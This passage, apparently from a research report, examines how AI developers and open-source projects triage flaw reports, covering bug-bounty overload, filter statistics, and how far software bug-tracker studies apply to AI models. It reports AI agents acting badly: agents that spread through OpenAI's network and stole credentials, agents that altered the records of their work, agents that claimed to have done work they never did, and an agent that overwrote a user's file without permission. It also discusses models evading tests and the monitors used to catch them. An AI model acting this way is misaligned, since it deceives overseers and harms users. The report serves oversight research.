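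Other reasonable assumptions reverse the answer. If the alert appears in half of all harmless runs, the chance of a breach falls to about 0.2% and pausing isn't worthwhile. If a pause prevents only one breach in four, pausing is worthwhile only when the chance of a breach is above 1%, slightly higher than the original 0.9%. Without OpenAI's figures, outsiders can't show that the on-call staff made a bad decision given what they knew.

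However, the staff had traced the alert to agents that were exchanging messages and moving through the network, which probably happens in far fewer harmless runs than an alert alone does. If 1% of harmless runs show this behaviour, the chance of a breach rises to about 8%, and a pause would be worthwhile even if it prevented only one breach in four. The staff could also have taken a few minutes to tell the people who train the models. Hindsight makes the danger look clearer than it was, which is a reasonable defence of letting the run continue but a much weaker one for leaving the company's leaders unaware of the message board.

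OpenAI thinks that better monitoring would have caught the agents in time. It already had programs that read the reasoning a model writes as it works. These covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring methods while studying this incident. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the on-call staff had already received an alert two weeks before the breach.

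## Can triage cope with floods of reports, and does automating it help?

OpenAI's on-call staff may have had many other alerts to deal with in June 2026, and people with too many alerts can't study each one closely. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how quickly a team can fall behind. In a simple queue, the average time from a report's arrival to the end of its triage is:

mean time in days = 1 / (reports the team can handle per day − reports that arrive per day)

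The table shows the results for a team that can handle 100 reports a day.

| Reports arriving per day | Mean time in the system | Average number of reports in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 day | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 day | 9 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 110 | No stable average | Grows by 10 a day |

If a team can handle 100 reports a day, going from 90 a day to 99 adds only 10% to the work, but the average report takes ten times as long to clear, including the wait. At 110 a day, the team falls behind by 3,650 reports in a year.

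The formula assumes that reports arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate. It also assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short ones and a few long ones), that the team works like a single triager who takes reports in order of arrival, and that no report leaves the queue early. The averages apply only after the queue has settled, which could take about a year at 99 reports a day. Real waits are often longer, because a new AI tool or a popular post can bring in many reports at once. The growth at 110 a day depends only on arrivals staying above capacity and nobody closing reports unread.

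Triagers can protect urgent reports by taking them first. Suppose five of the 110 daily reports are labeled urgent, and the team interrupts other work to handle them. Each takes an average of 1/(100 − 5) day, or about 15 minutes, but the backlog of other reports still grows by ten a day. A serious report that is wrongly rated low joins that backlog, so a wrong rating does more damage when the team is overloaded.

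### What AI-written reports did to curl

curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has billions of installations and a small security team. In September 2025 the team had seven members, who received three or four reports a week and usually replied within an hour, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer.

In July, Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of the year's submissions were "AI slop" and that only about 5% had identified genuine vulnerabilities. One example in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened.

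curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. By then its bounty had paid out more than $100,000 and led to about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to The Stack. Ending the payments didn't reduce the number of reports for long. The table combines the July 2025 estimates with later figures from Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), *curl up 2026 summary* and the newsletter *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026.

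| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day | Not given |
| October 2026 | About 10 a day for several days | Not given |

The reports also got much better. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports that curl received in the preceding months.

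Ending the bounty may have helped, because it removed the financial reason to submit guesses. But AI models were improving at the same time, and people from more than 20 other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll they were seeing the same trend, so better tools probably explain much of the change.

Some AI-assisted reports have been very valuable. Over about a year, engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 vulnerabilities that curl later published, more than anyone else had found, according to *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026). Anthropic found a high-severity flaw, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 14 November 2026. It was curl's first flaw of that severity since 2023, and Stenberg said the project brought a release forward by a few weeks to fix it.

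In January, before this improvement, *AI noise and the effect it's having on vulnerability disclosure programs* (Munro, 2026) urged companies to exclude findings made by AI, or at least to make people combine similar ones. Munro was concerned that researchers with important discoveries couldn't get attention. By October, a ban on AI would have excluded every recent report to curl, including the most serious.

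Correct reports can overwhelm a team more easily than false ones because they take longer to handle. According to Stenberg's slides, each report takes hours to days of work. If a report takes one person a day on average, ten reports a day would keep ten people busy, and curl's security team had seven members in 2025. Stenberg also quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them cost $128,000 in engineers' time. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to generate and $36 to check.

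### How overload changed curl's rules

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in its public issue tracker, while reports of high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes the change entirely to the "avalanche" of reports. In recent years, the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions were below high severity.

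Working in public lets more people help assess reports and check fixes, and it lets outsiders challenge a dismissal. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) describes a public label for reports the team has judged to contain no vulnerability, and promises to reconsider if someone makes a convincing argument. The bookkeeping firm, which can't see the developer's tracker, would benefit from something similar.

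Public reports let attackers read about a flaw before curl has fixed it. Stenberg accepts this risk for less serious flaws. He doubts that researchers will post a severe one by mistake, because he thinks they almost never understate a problem. That may be true of security researchers, who gain recognition for finding serious flaws, but ordinary bug reporters often fail to recognise a security problem.

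curl has also raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg's reason is that AI tools often find problems that appear only with combinations of options nobody is likely to use. The team still treats these as bugs, so it hasn't dismissed them entirely. But a flaw that counted as a vulnerability in 2025 may not count as one now, which makes it harder to compare the confirmed share over time.

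### GitHub and Google restrict their bounties

Larger companies have also struggled. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it was restructuring its bounty because its queue of reports was growing. It didn't publish the number of reports or the share that were valid. It now has a permanent invitation-only programme with higher payments and faster replies. Researchers can qualify with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low.

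GitHub cut the payment for a critical finding in its public programme from $20,000–$30,000 or more to a fixed $10,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). It also set a minimum for "signal", a score that HackerOne calculates from a researcher's earlier reports. People below the minimum can still send up to four initial reports.

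In an earlier post, GitHub had started requiring reports to include a working demonstration of the attack. It welcomes AI-assisted reports as long as the researcher has checked them. But it generally considers users responsible when they give an AI tool untrusted content and the tool does something unexpected. Under that rule, a triager could reject the bookkeeping firm's report if the agent had read hidden instructions on a web page that the customer asked it to open.

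Google went further with its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. In March 2026, it began requiring stronger proof, such as a reproduction in its OSS-Fuzz testing service, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). On 1 October, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google as saying that it had received many more automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google gave no counts and promised an update in early 2027.

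The freeze is partial. Google still accepts reports about the software supply chain, and its Cloud and AI bounties cover open-source projects closely linked to those products (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

Google's statement seems to conflict with Stenberg's view that worthless reports have nearly disappeared. Google offered up to $31,337 for a report, while curl pays nothing, so Google may attract more guesses. Google and Stenberg may also be counting different things. At curl in April, about 85% of reports weren't confirmed vulnerabilities either, but many of them described real bugs. If Google counts only vulnerabilities as valid, its reports could be much like curl's. Without a breakdown of Google's reports, nobody outside the company can tell how many useful ones the freeze will turn away.

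Some bug bounties are growing even as others are cut back. HackerOne paused submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty in April (Privacy Guides, *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty*, 2026). But in November, OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, 2026). Earlier in the year, Google said it expected to pay more in total in 2026 than its record $17.1 million in 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

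### Can AI tell which reports matter?

If AI can write reports faster than people can read them, developers could use a language model to classify reports, rank them or close the ones it rates as unimportant. Its usefulness depends on how well it rates severity, and two scans of curl's code offer some evidence on this.

In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that looks for vulnerabilities in important open-source software, sent the curl project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports what the maintainers decided.

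| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings the scanner called vulnerabilities, 41 (91%) were real problems, but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. The one completely wrong finding came with advice that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. The scanner listed another 23 findings as ordinary bugs. The maintainers hadn't analysed those when Stenberg wrote, so it isn't clear whether any were vulnerabilities.

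An earlier scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model had a similar result. It reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the curl team agreed with only one. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

These scans probably understate what AI could do as a triager. Anthropic had asked the scanner to look for vulnerabilities, and a model told to be sceptical might have rejected more of the 36 bugs. curl had also just raised its standard, and the scanner may not have had information about the change. People find the same distinction hard, as Stenberg acknowledges. Still, a developer that let a similar system set severity ratings unsupervised would probably get far too many high ones.

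Asad and colleagues found a related trade-off when they tested a language model on older bug reports. More detailed categories reduced the model's false alarms but made it miss more real bugs, so a developer can choose which error it prefers but can't expect to avoid both.

### What a filter does when serious reports are rare

Suppose a developer receives 10,000 reports, of which 50 are serious. Its filter passes 90% of the serious reports to a person (90% sensitivity) and rejects 95% of the others (95% specificity).

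| | Passed to a person | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious reports | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other reports | About 498 | About 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | About 543 | About 9,457 | 10,000 |

Only about 8% of the reports that reach a person are serious, even though the filter is right about 95% of the time. Reports that aren't serious outnumber the serious ones by 199 to one, so a small error rate produces many false alarms. Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to about 100, and nearly a third of the reports passed on would then be serious.

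The filter would still help an overloaded team a great deal. If the team had time to read only 543 reports and chose them at random, it would read about three of the serious ones. With the filter, it would read 45 of them. The five lost reports are a strong objection to the filter if the team could otherwise read everything, but a weak one if it would otherwise leave most reports unread.

A developer might prefer a model that ranks reports and closes none. That makes it easier to recover from a mistake, but only if somebody eventually reads the lower part of the list. If 110 reports arrive each day and people can read only 100, the reports at the bottom may never be read, just as if the model had closed them.

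Serious reports that the filter has wrongly rejected are also hard to find. If staff read 100 of the rejected reports at random, they have about a 5% chance of finding any of the five. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to read about 4,300. Staff could do less work by adding copies of known serious reports to the queue and counting how many the filter rejects, although this is weak evidence of how it handles kinds of problem that nobody has recognised before.

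A second filter could help if the developer passes on any report that either filter accepts. If each has the same accuracy and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would miss about one serious report in 100, while false alarms would nearly double to about 970. But two language models may well wrongly reject the same unusual report, in which case the second filter would help little.

### Finding failures in users' reactions

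All these filters depend on somebody sending a report. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI instead tried looking for failures directly in past ChatGPT conversations, using reasoning models as "AI judges" where users' settings allowed it.

The judges look for conversations in which the user becomes unhappier. They then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and quote evidence from the conversation. Finally, AI groups the problems to show which ones recur.

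In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data without specifying whether to delete a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking first or making a backup. The user ran it, lost the data and complained. In another conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. Neither user had to find a reporting form or know that OpenAI would consider the behaviour a fault.

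Conversations in which users became unhappier were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Unhappiness is therefore a useful but weak clue. Suppose users become unhappier in 5% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, the judges would examine only the 5,000 in which users became unhappier, and 100 of those would contain violations. Another 950 conversations with violations would be among the 95,000 that the judges didn't examine.

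The method is also poorly suited to detecting harm that users don't notice or that makes them happier. The bookkeeping firm's customer got the PDF and had no reason to complain. Many users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so their reactions might have made its behaviour look good. Sheahan reports that the judges found some problems users didn't seem to notice, but only in conversations that had already gone badly in some other way.

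OpenAI tested the judges on a mixture of real conversations and examples from red-teamers. Newer models did better than older ones at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and their severity ratings were closer to those of human experts. But OpenAI deliberately made problems more common in the test than in ordinary use, so the judges' precision would be lower in practice. This effect can be large. In the earlier example, if half the reports were serious, about 95% of those the filter passed on would be serious, compared with 8% in the developer's actual queue.

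Sheahan doesn't say how many false alarms the judges raise in ordinary use. False alarms matter much less if OpenAI uses the method to find recurring problems than if staff have to investigate each conversation separately, because a group of 200 similar conversations can be informative even if the judges were wrong about some of them. But grouping might miss a serious failure that occurs in only one conversation.

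### Whom would each remedy shut out?

Developers can also try to reduce the number of reports that reach them. Each way of doing this makes reporting harder for different people.

| Remedy | Example | Who would have trouble reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Submission limit | curl allows each contributor two open code changes at a time | Researchers with many real findings |
| Fee or deposit | A $25 deposit, which the reporter loses if the report is rejected | Users who don't expect a reward |
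| Reputation gate | GitHub's minimum signal score | First-time reporters |
| Required evidence | GitHub's demand for a working attack | Users without technical skills; anyone reporting a rare behaviour |
| Automated reproduction | A program reruns the reporter's test | Anyone whose problem depends on private files, a long conversation or chance |

A submission limit does the most harm to the researchers who find the most flaws. If curl had applied its limit on code changes to vulnerability reports, Aisle would have had to wait for the team to deal with two findings before sending a third. That delay might be tolerable for minor flaws, and the limit would encourage researchers to send the most serious ones first. But someone who sends junk can evade the limit by opening several accounts, which an established company probably won't do.

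A deposit discourages people from submitting guesses. If a valid report earns $2,000 and a guess has a 1% chance of being valid, the expected reward is $20 and the expected loss from a $25 deposit is $24.75, so guessing loses money on average. A careful researcher with a 15% chance of success has an expected reward of $300 and an expected loss of about $21. Someone who only wants to warn the developer has no reward to offset the possible loss, so the deposit is most likely to deter people acting out of public spirit.

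Reputation gates favour people with a record of accepted reports, and that record partly reflects access as well as skill. GitHub's gate is less severe because it allows newcomers four initial reports. But if each of those reports had about a 15% chance of being confirmed as a vulnerability, the average for reports to curl in April, roughly half of newcomers would have nothing confirmed after four attempts.

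Requiring evidence used to work well for excluding invented reports. It now does less to limit AI-written ones because, as Stenberg notes, a reporter can get a working demonstration with "just a prompt or two". A customer who saw an agent behave strangely once may find the requirement much harder to meet than someone who runs an AI scanner on public code. Asking for better evidence may also not be enough, since Google tightened its rules in March and still froze the programme in October.

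Automated reproduction moves some of this work from the reporter to the developer. It can quickly show that a reported crash isn't real, but it can't show whether a real bug matters. Most of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner described real problems, so rerunning their tests would probably have left curl's maintainers with nearly as much to assess. Automated reproduction of a model's behaviour would also need enough runs to reveal a rare event and a reliable way to recognise it.

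The bookkeeping firm, with only one line in a log as evidence, could still submit its report under a submission limit and might pay a deposit. The report would use one of the firm's four attempts under GitHub's gate. The firm could not provide a working demonstration if one were required, and automated reproduction would probably find nothing in ten runs. These last two remedies look the most objective, but they would be the most likely to reject the firm's report.

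Munro suggests letting researchers who don't want a bounty contact a company directly when a flaw is serious. This would help the firm, which wants the developer to fix the problem and doesn't expect to be paid. But curl has offered no money since February and still received ten reports a day in October, so a developer that opens such a route would need staff to read the reports.

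## How far do findings from software bug trackers apply to AI models?

Most of the statistics on how people handle reports come from studies of ordinary software such as Firefox, Eclipse and Windows. An AI developer can rely on them only if those studies are accurate and a model's behaviour resembles a software bug in the relevant ways.

### How reliable are the software studies?

The research draws heavily on a few large projects. Eclipse and Mozilla supplied data for studies of reporter reputation, severity, duplicates and non-reproducible bugs, so an unusual practice at either project could affect several findings that look independent. Many of the studies are also more than ten years old. Age seems to matter more for exact figures than for general findings. Wang and Kagdi found in 2018 that a reporter's reputation still helped predict fixes, as it had at Microsoft in 2010. However, the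 accuracy of duplicate-detection tools differed significantly between older and newer reports.

A more basic weakness is that researchers usually take their labels from the triagers whose decisions they are studying. *The Secret Life of Bugs* (Aranda and Venolia, 2009) examined how reliable bug records are, using ten recently closed bugs at Microsoft, nine chosen at random, and interviews with 26 people about what had happened. The records were wrong or misleading in seven cases and incomplete in all ten. One bug was labelled "won't fix" when it should have been labelled "by design". For a security bug, an automated search of the electronic records found 11 events and five people, while Aranda and Venolia found 138 events and 27 people by reading the records themselves.

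*The Secret Life of Bugs* examined ten bugs, too few to give an error rate. In a survey by the same researchers, 10% of respondents called the resolution label on their latest bug inaccurate, but only 110 of the 1,500 people contacted replied. A study of thousands of reports can tolerate some random errors, but it can't correct for triagers who consistently choose "cannot reproduce" when they mean "no time". In a 2021 review with the same title as the paper, Wilson complains that many studies of bug-tracker data still don't consider what the records leave out.

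### Bias in bug-fix data

To find out which code contained a bug, researchers have to link the bug report to the change that fixed it. They usually do this by searching developers' notes on each change for bug numbers, which developers often leave out. *Fair and Balanced?* (Bird, Bachmann and colleagues, 2009) tested whether the linked bugs were typical of all fixed bugs. The table measures experience by how many bugs a person had already marked as fixed.

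| Project | Fixed bugs | Share linked to a code change | Median experience, all fixed bugs | Median experience, linked bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 1,383 | 50% | 26 | 31 |
| AspectJ | 1,121 | 31% | 114 | 89 |
| Eclipse | 113,877 | 31% | 188 | 457 |
| Gnome | 117,021 | 39% | 179 | 218 |
| NetBeans | 68,299 | 55% | 227 | 277 |
| OpenOffice | 33,924 | 8% | 149 | 219 |

In the four largest projects, experienced people had clearly handled more of the linked bugs, but the differences in Apache and AspectJ could be due to chance. In Apache, Gnome and the researchers' own Eclipse data, developers had linked severe bugs less often than minor ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In Apache, developers had linked 63% of the fixed minor bugs but only 15% of the fixed "blockers", the most severe kind. A study of only the linked bugs would therefore underrepresent the most severe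 ones.

A replication by Nguyen, Adams and Hassan (2010), *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets*, had mixed results. It used data from IBM's Jazz project, where developers had to link every code change to a report. About 82% of the 13,367 fixed reports had a link. The bias towards minor bugs was absent, but the bias towards experienced developers remained. The linked share also rose from 79% to 84% over five milestones, a trend that Bird's team hadn't found elsewhere. Nguyen, Adams and Hassan concluded that such biases probably come from the way people develop software. But with 82% of reports linked, the linked reports can't differ much from the whole set, so the study could easily have missed a small bias.

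Researchers also disagree about how much mislabelled data matters. In Jazz, counting every linked report as a defect gave nearly the same ranking of software packages as counting only real defects (a correlation of 0.94). Tantithamthavorn (2017) found that mislabelled reports didn't reduce the precision of models that predict where defects will occur. Herbold, Trautsch and Trautsch (2022), in the journal version of *Problems with SZZ and Features*, call inaccurate labels a severe threat to that kind of research. Even if mislabelling does little harm there, it can still matter in triage, because errors can partly cancel out when researchers count defects across a whole package but not when a triager decides on one report.

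Most studies of triage use the tracker's own records and don't need links to code, so they avoid the bias that Bird's team found. They are still biased if the information missing from those records mostly concerns severe bugs or inexperienced people.

### What do studies of AI projects cover?

Most research on AI projects concerns the code around models, so it may not be much more direct evidence than research on other software. The six machine-learning libraries studied by Adekunle and colleagues had familiar problems. Many reports lacked a proper category, and in most of the libraries, the number of people working on a report had little relation to how long it stayed open. But a library such as TensorFlow is conventional software, and a fault in it usually has a cause that an engineer can find in the code.

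The same is true of much of the newer research. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) analyses 5,669 bug reports about five frameworks, which are collections of code for building agents. *When Agents Fail* (2026) examines 1,268 examples of bugs that developers ran into while building agents. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) covers discussions of settings that let a downloaded model run its own code. These settings create a security risk, but the risk doesn't depend on what the model says.

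Some of these studies also leave out open or dismissed reports, which matter most here. *Demystifying Issues, Causes and Solutions in LLM Open-Source Projects* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2024) sampled 994 closed issues from 15 projects. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) includes only bugs with confirmed fixes and excludes duplicates and issues that developers marked "not planned". Selecting reports this way is sensible for studying the causes of bugs, but it can't show how often developers dismiss valid reports.

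Hugging Face hosts user discussions about the models themselves. For *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read 662 of these discussions, covering 38 models. Access and licensing came up in 137 of them, and running or deploying a model in 121. Only four concerned bias or content moderation. The low count doesn't show that safety problems are rare, because people who download models have different concerns from people who chat with them. The researchers also excluded models whose discussions were mainly political or non-technical, which may have removed some complaints about moderation.

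The closest evidence comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*. An agent's harness is the code that gives the model its instructions, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. The researchers looked for failures that needed both a particular response from the model and a harness that handled it badly. They searched the trackers of two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and two frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI. Of 3,037 reports with enough discussion to analyse, 255 (8.4%) described such a failure.

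The table shows how developers responded to the four most common kinds of model behaviour for which this comparison is useful.

| What the model did | Reports | Developers merged a change to the harness | Developers said the model needed to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored instructions | 67 | 16% | 33% |
| Made false claims about its work or surroundings | 20 | 5% | 25% |
| Gave a tool unexpected input | 62 | 35% | 8% |
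| Replied in a format the harness couldn't read | 49 | 37% | 10% |

Developers more often changed the harness when the failure looked like an ordinary programming problem. This is partly because the study included LangChain and CrewAI reports only if someone had already proposed a code change, and 39 of the 49 format problems came from those two projects. This selection rule explains less of the result for unexpected tool input, since most of those reports came from Codex and Gemini-CLI.

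A developer who blames the model hasn't necessarily dismissed the report, because the company may fix the problem in later training without updating the tracker. Developers joined the discussion of 46% of the 255 reports without settling where the fix belonged, and never replied to another 15%. The share with no reply is probably higher for reports in general, because the researchers had filtered out those that attracted little discussion.

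### Is there a correct answer?

A crash almost always counts as a fault, but an agent can fail while appearing to work normally, as happened in 108 of Chen's 255 cases. These silent errors made up 72 of the 87 cases in which the model ignored instructions or made false claims. Stack traces help developers fix software bugs, but this finding should apply less to agents because silent errors don't produce stack traces. The nearest substitute is a log of the model's tool calls.

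The findings about wrong categories and inconsistent severity ratings should apply even more strongly to AI models. Software developers disagree about how to classify and rate bugs even though they usually have a specification to consult, and AI developers often have none for a model's behaviour. Some behaviour is clearly wrong even without a specification, such as an agent claiming to have run a test that it never ran.

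### Can anyone confirm the fix?

An engineer can often confirm a software fix by rerunning a test that used to fail. This is harder with a model because its answers vary, so a few clean runs don't confirm a fix, just as they don't disprove a report. It is harder still when a fix only makes the behaviour less common. Suppose a change reduces the bookkeeping assistant's uploads from 5% of runs to 2.5%. The developer would need about 900 runs before the change and 900 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement with a standard statistical test.

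Chen and colleagues suggest saving the response that caused a failure and replaying it to test a repaired harness. This would make the test repeatable, but it would show only that the harness can handle that response, and the model might produce a slightly different one next time. The software finding that a "fixed" label can be wrong should therefore apply even more strongly to models, especially when the developer has tried to change the model itself.

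### Does the fix cause other problems?

A software fix can break other features, but engineers can usually see which code they changed and test the features that depend on it. Many fixes to an AI model's harness, the code around the model, are similarly narrow. In Gemini-CLI, for example, developers stopped a crash by rejecting requests to read a file when the model hadn't given a file path. Retraining, by contrast, changes weights that the model uses for many other tasks. Even one new instruction can have wide effects, as Anthropic found when a limit on reply length made its coding agent's work worse.

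Developers therefore have better reasons to postpone a fix to a model. One Codex user reported that the agent had overwritten their changes to a file without permission, and suggested checking the file's version before each edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the company had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". Panichella's team found that few "won't fix" reports describe accepted bugs. This probably applies less to models, because developers will more often leave a real problem alone while they wait for a new version.

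Changes can also fix other problems by accident. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Jazz's fixed reports that had no linked code change. In about half of them, another change had apparently fixed the problem. A new version of a model could likewise fix the problems in many old reports at once, but the developer would have to test them again to know which ones.

### How unequal are the harms?

Most bug studies count reports, so a typo in a menu counts as much as a fault that destroys data. This matters more when a few reports account for most of the possible harm. Suppose 999 reports each describe a problem that would do one day's worth of damage, and one describes a problem that would do 9,000 days' worth. A triage method that acts on 950 of the ordinary reports but misses the serious one prevents less than 10% of the damage, while one that acts on the serious report and only 500 ordinary ones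 prevents 95%.

Average accuracy figures from software should therefore carry less weight for AI models, and findings about underrated and hidden security problems should carry more. Security teams already deal with a few faults that matter far more than the rest, so the studies of Cisco and Chromium are probably better guides than studies of ordinary bugs. They are still imperfect, because a security fault usually needs an attacker to cause harm, whereas a model's behaviour can harm many people without one.

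The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger. *Impact of Installation Counts on Perceived Quality* (2011) found that a package's popularity limited how many defects people reported in Debian, a free operating system. This finding should apply directly to AI models. A widely used chatbot will attract many complaints about small faults, while an unreleased model has no customers to report anything, even if it is far more capable.

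### Can the system alter the evidence?

An AI agent can write a plausible account of work it never did. Ordinary software bugs can destroy a log or disappear when an engineer looks for them, but they don't produce such accounts. One Codex agent described running an app, opening the browser's developer tools and inspecting a network request, although the user had never given it access to those tools and the harness had no record of the calls. A CrewAI agent returned what looked like web search results without running a search.

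In both cases, the harness's records revealed the problem. Those records are much less useful if the agent can change them, as agents did in some of the transcripts from OpenAI's July tests. The finding that detailed bug reports help software developers should still hold for evidence the model can't edit, but it should hold less well for the model's own explanation of what it did. A customer who asks the bookkeeping assistant where it sent a file may get a confident but false answer and include it in the report.

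If an AI model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even thousands of clean test runs could be misleading. Studies of bug trackers offer little help with this problem because they assume that a faulty program doesn't change its behaviour to avoid detection. The closest software parallel is malware, some of which behaves harmlessly when it detects a test environment.

### Which findings transfer best?

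Findings about people and organisations should transfer best, because AI developers also have busy staff, unclear ownership and incomplete records. Findings that depend on how code works need more caution.

| Finding from software | What it mainly depends on | Likely effect for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Triagers pay more attention to people they know | People | Carries over |
| People without specialist knowledge overlook security problems | People | Grows stronger |
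| People disagree about severity | People, and how clear the scale is | Grows stronger |
| Reports move between teams that dispute the cause | Organisation | Grows stronger |
| Inactivity rules close reports of real problems | Organisation | Carries over |
| Steps to reproduce and stack traces help developers find a fault | Code | Weakens |
| Similar reports usually have the same cause | Code, and how people describe faults | Weakens |
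| A passing test is good evidence of a fix | Code | Weakens considerably |

The evidence for these judgements is uneven. The disputes that Chen's team found over where to repair an agent support the prediction about ownership, and the OpenAI warnings of 2026 show how knowledge can fail to spread beyond one team. The evidence on reputation from AI developers is mainly the experiences of a few jailbreak researchers. Even where a finding applies to AI models, the percentages may differ, since the share of reports that developers fixed varied widely even between Firefox and Eclipse.

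Organisations also differ in their incentives. An open-source volunteer may close a report to save time, while a company may worry about delaying a launch or being sued. Microsoft's incentives probably resemble an AI lab's more closely than Eclipse's do, but the Microsoft studies come from a period when the company released major versions of Windows years apart. An AI developer may replace a model before anyone has finished investigating reports about it.

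The findings about how people triage reports will also become less relevant if language models take over more of the work. A model has no colleagues to favour, though it may still learn from the staff's past decisions to favour well-known reporters.

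## What should labs and deployers change?

A developer can lose a report at any stage, so the changes worth considering range from the form for submitting a report to checks on closed reports. Most are new or only proposed, and nobody has measured how well they work. The case for them depends mainly on the failures they would address.

### One form for every affected developer

The bookkeeping firm's engineer may not know where to report the upload. Even if the report reaches one developer, other companies whose models behave the same way probably won't hear about it. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and found large differences. Three accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. OpenAI's bounty form had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on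 AI systems, had 53. Only two systems included a question about whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients considered this critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

The same team built FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. It starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
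- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which questions appear next. If the third answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the authorities instead of accepting the report, because possessing such material even as evidence can be a crime. Everyone else must complete six fields and can complete up to 30. The engineer wouldn't have to decide whether the upload was a security vulnerability or a behavioural flaw, because the form accepts both.

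FLARE-AI then suggests developers, security agencies and databases that might need the report, and the reporter chooses among them. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate that reporting a flaw separately to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. But when they released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026, it was still a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. For the others, reporters got a list of recipients and a file they could submit on their own.

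Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. The team then fixed problems such as confusing terms and a missing "unknown" option. These tests show that people can use the form, but Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether it speeds up triage. It could also slow triage. A report sent to ten developers takes up five hours of staff time if each spends half an hour on it, and whether that time is well spent depends on how many of the ten models have the flaw.

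Developers could also reply to more of the reports they get. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days, but directs AI safety issues to other channels. In *About Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses reports*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that people who submit comprehensive reports probably won't hear back. One complaint is weak evidence, though Barton-Cooper had a similar experience with xAI. An automatic reply with a tracking number takes almost no effort, but a commitment that a person will read the report within three days would be much more useful.

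### Pause first, investigate afterwards

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were moving through the company's network, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes a new rule that makes pausing the default. Automated monitors check models' reasoning and actions for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to bypass safeguards, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

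The rule might have limited the damage on 19 July. Two hours and 40 minutes after that day's alert, agents stole the credentials that let them read OpenAI's secrets. A pause half an hour after the alert would have prevented the theft, but responders traced the alert to the hacking tests only later, so they might not have known what to pause. OpenAI is developing tools to halt all tests of a given type at once and to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

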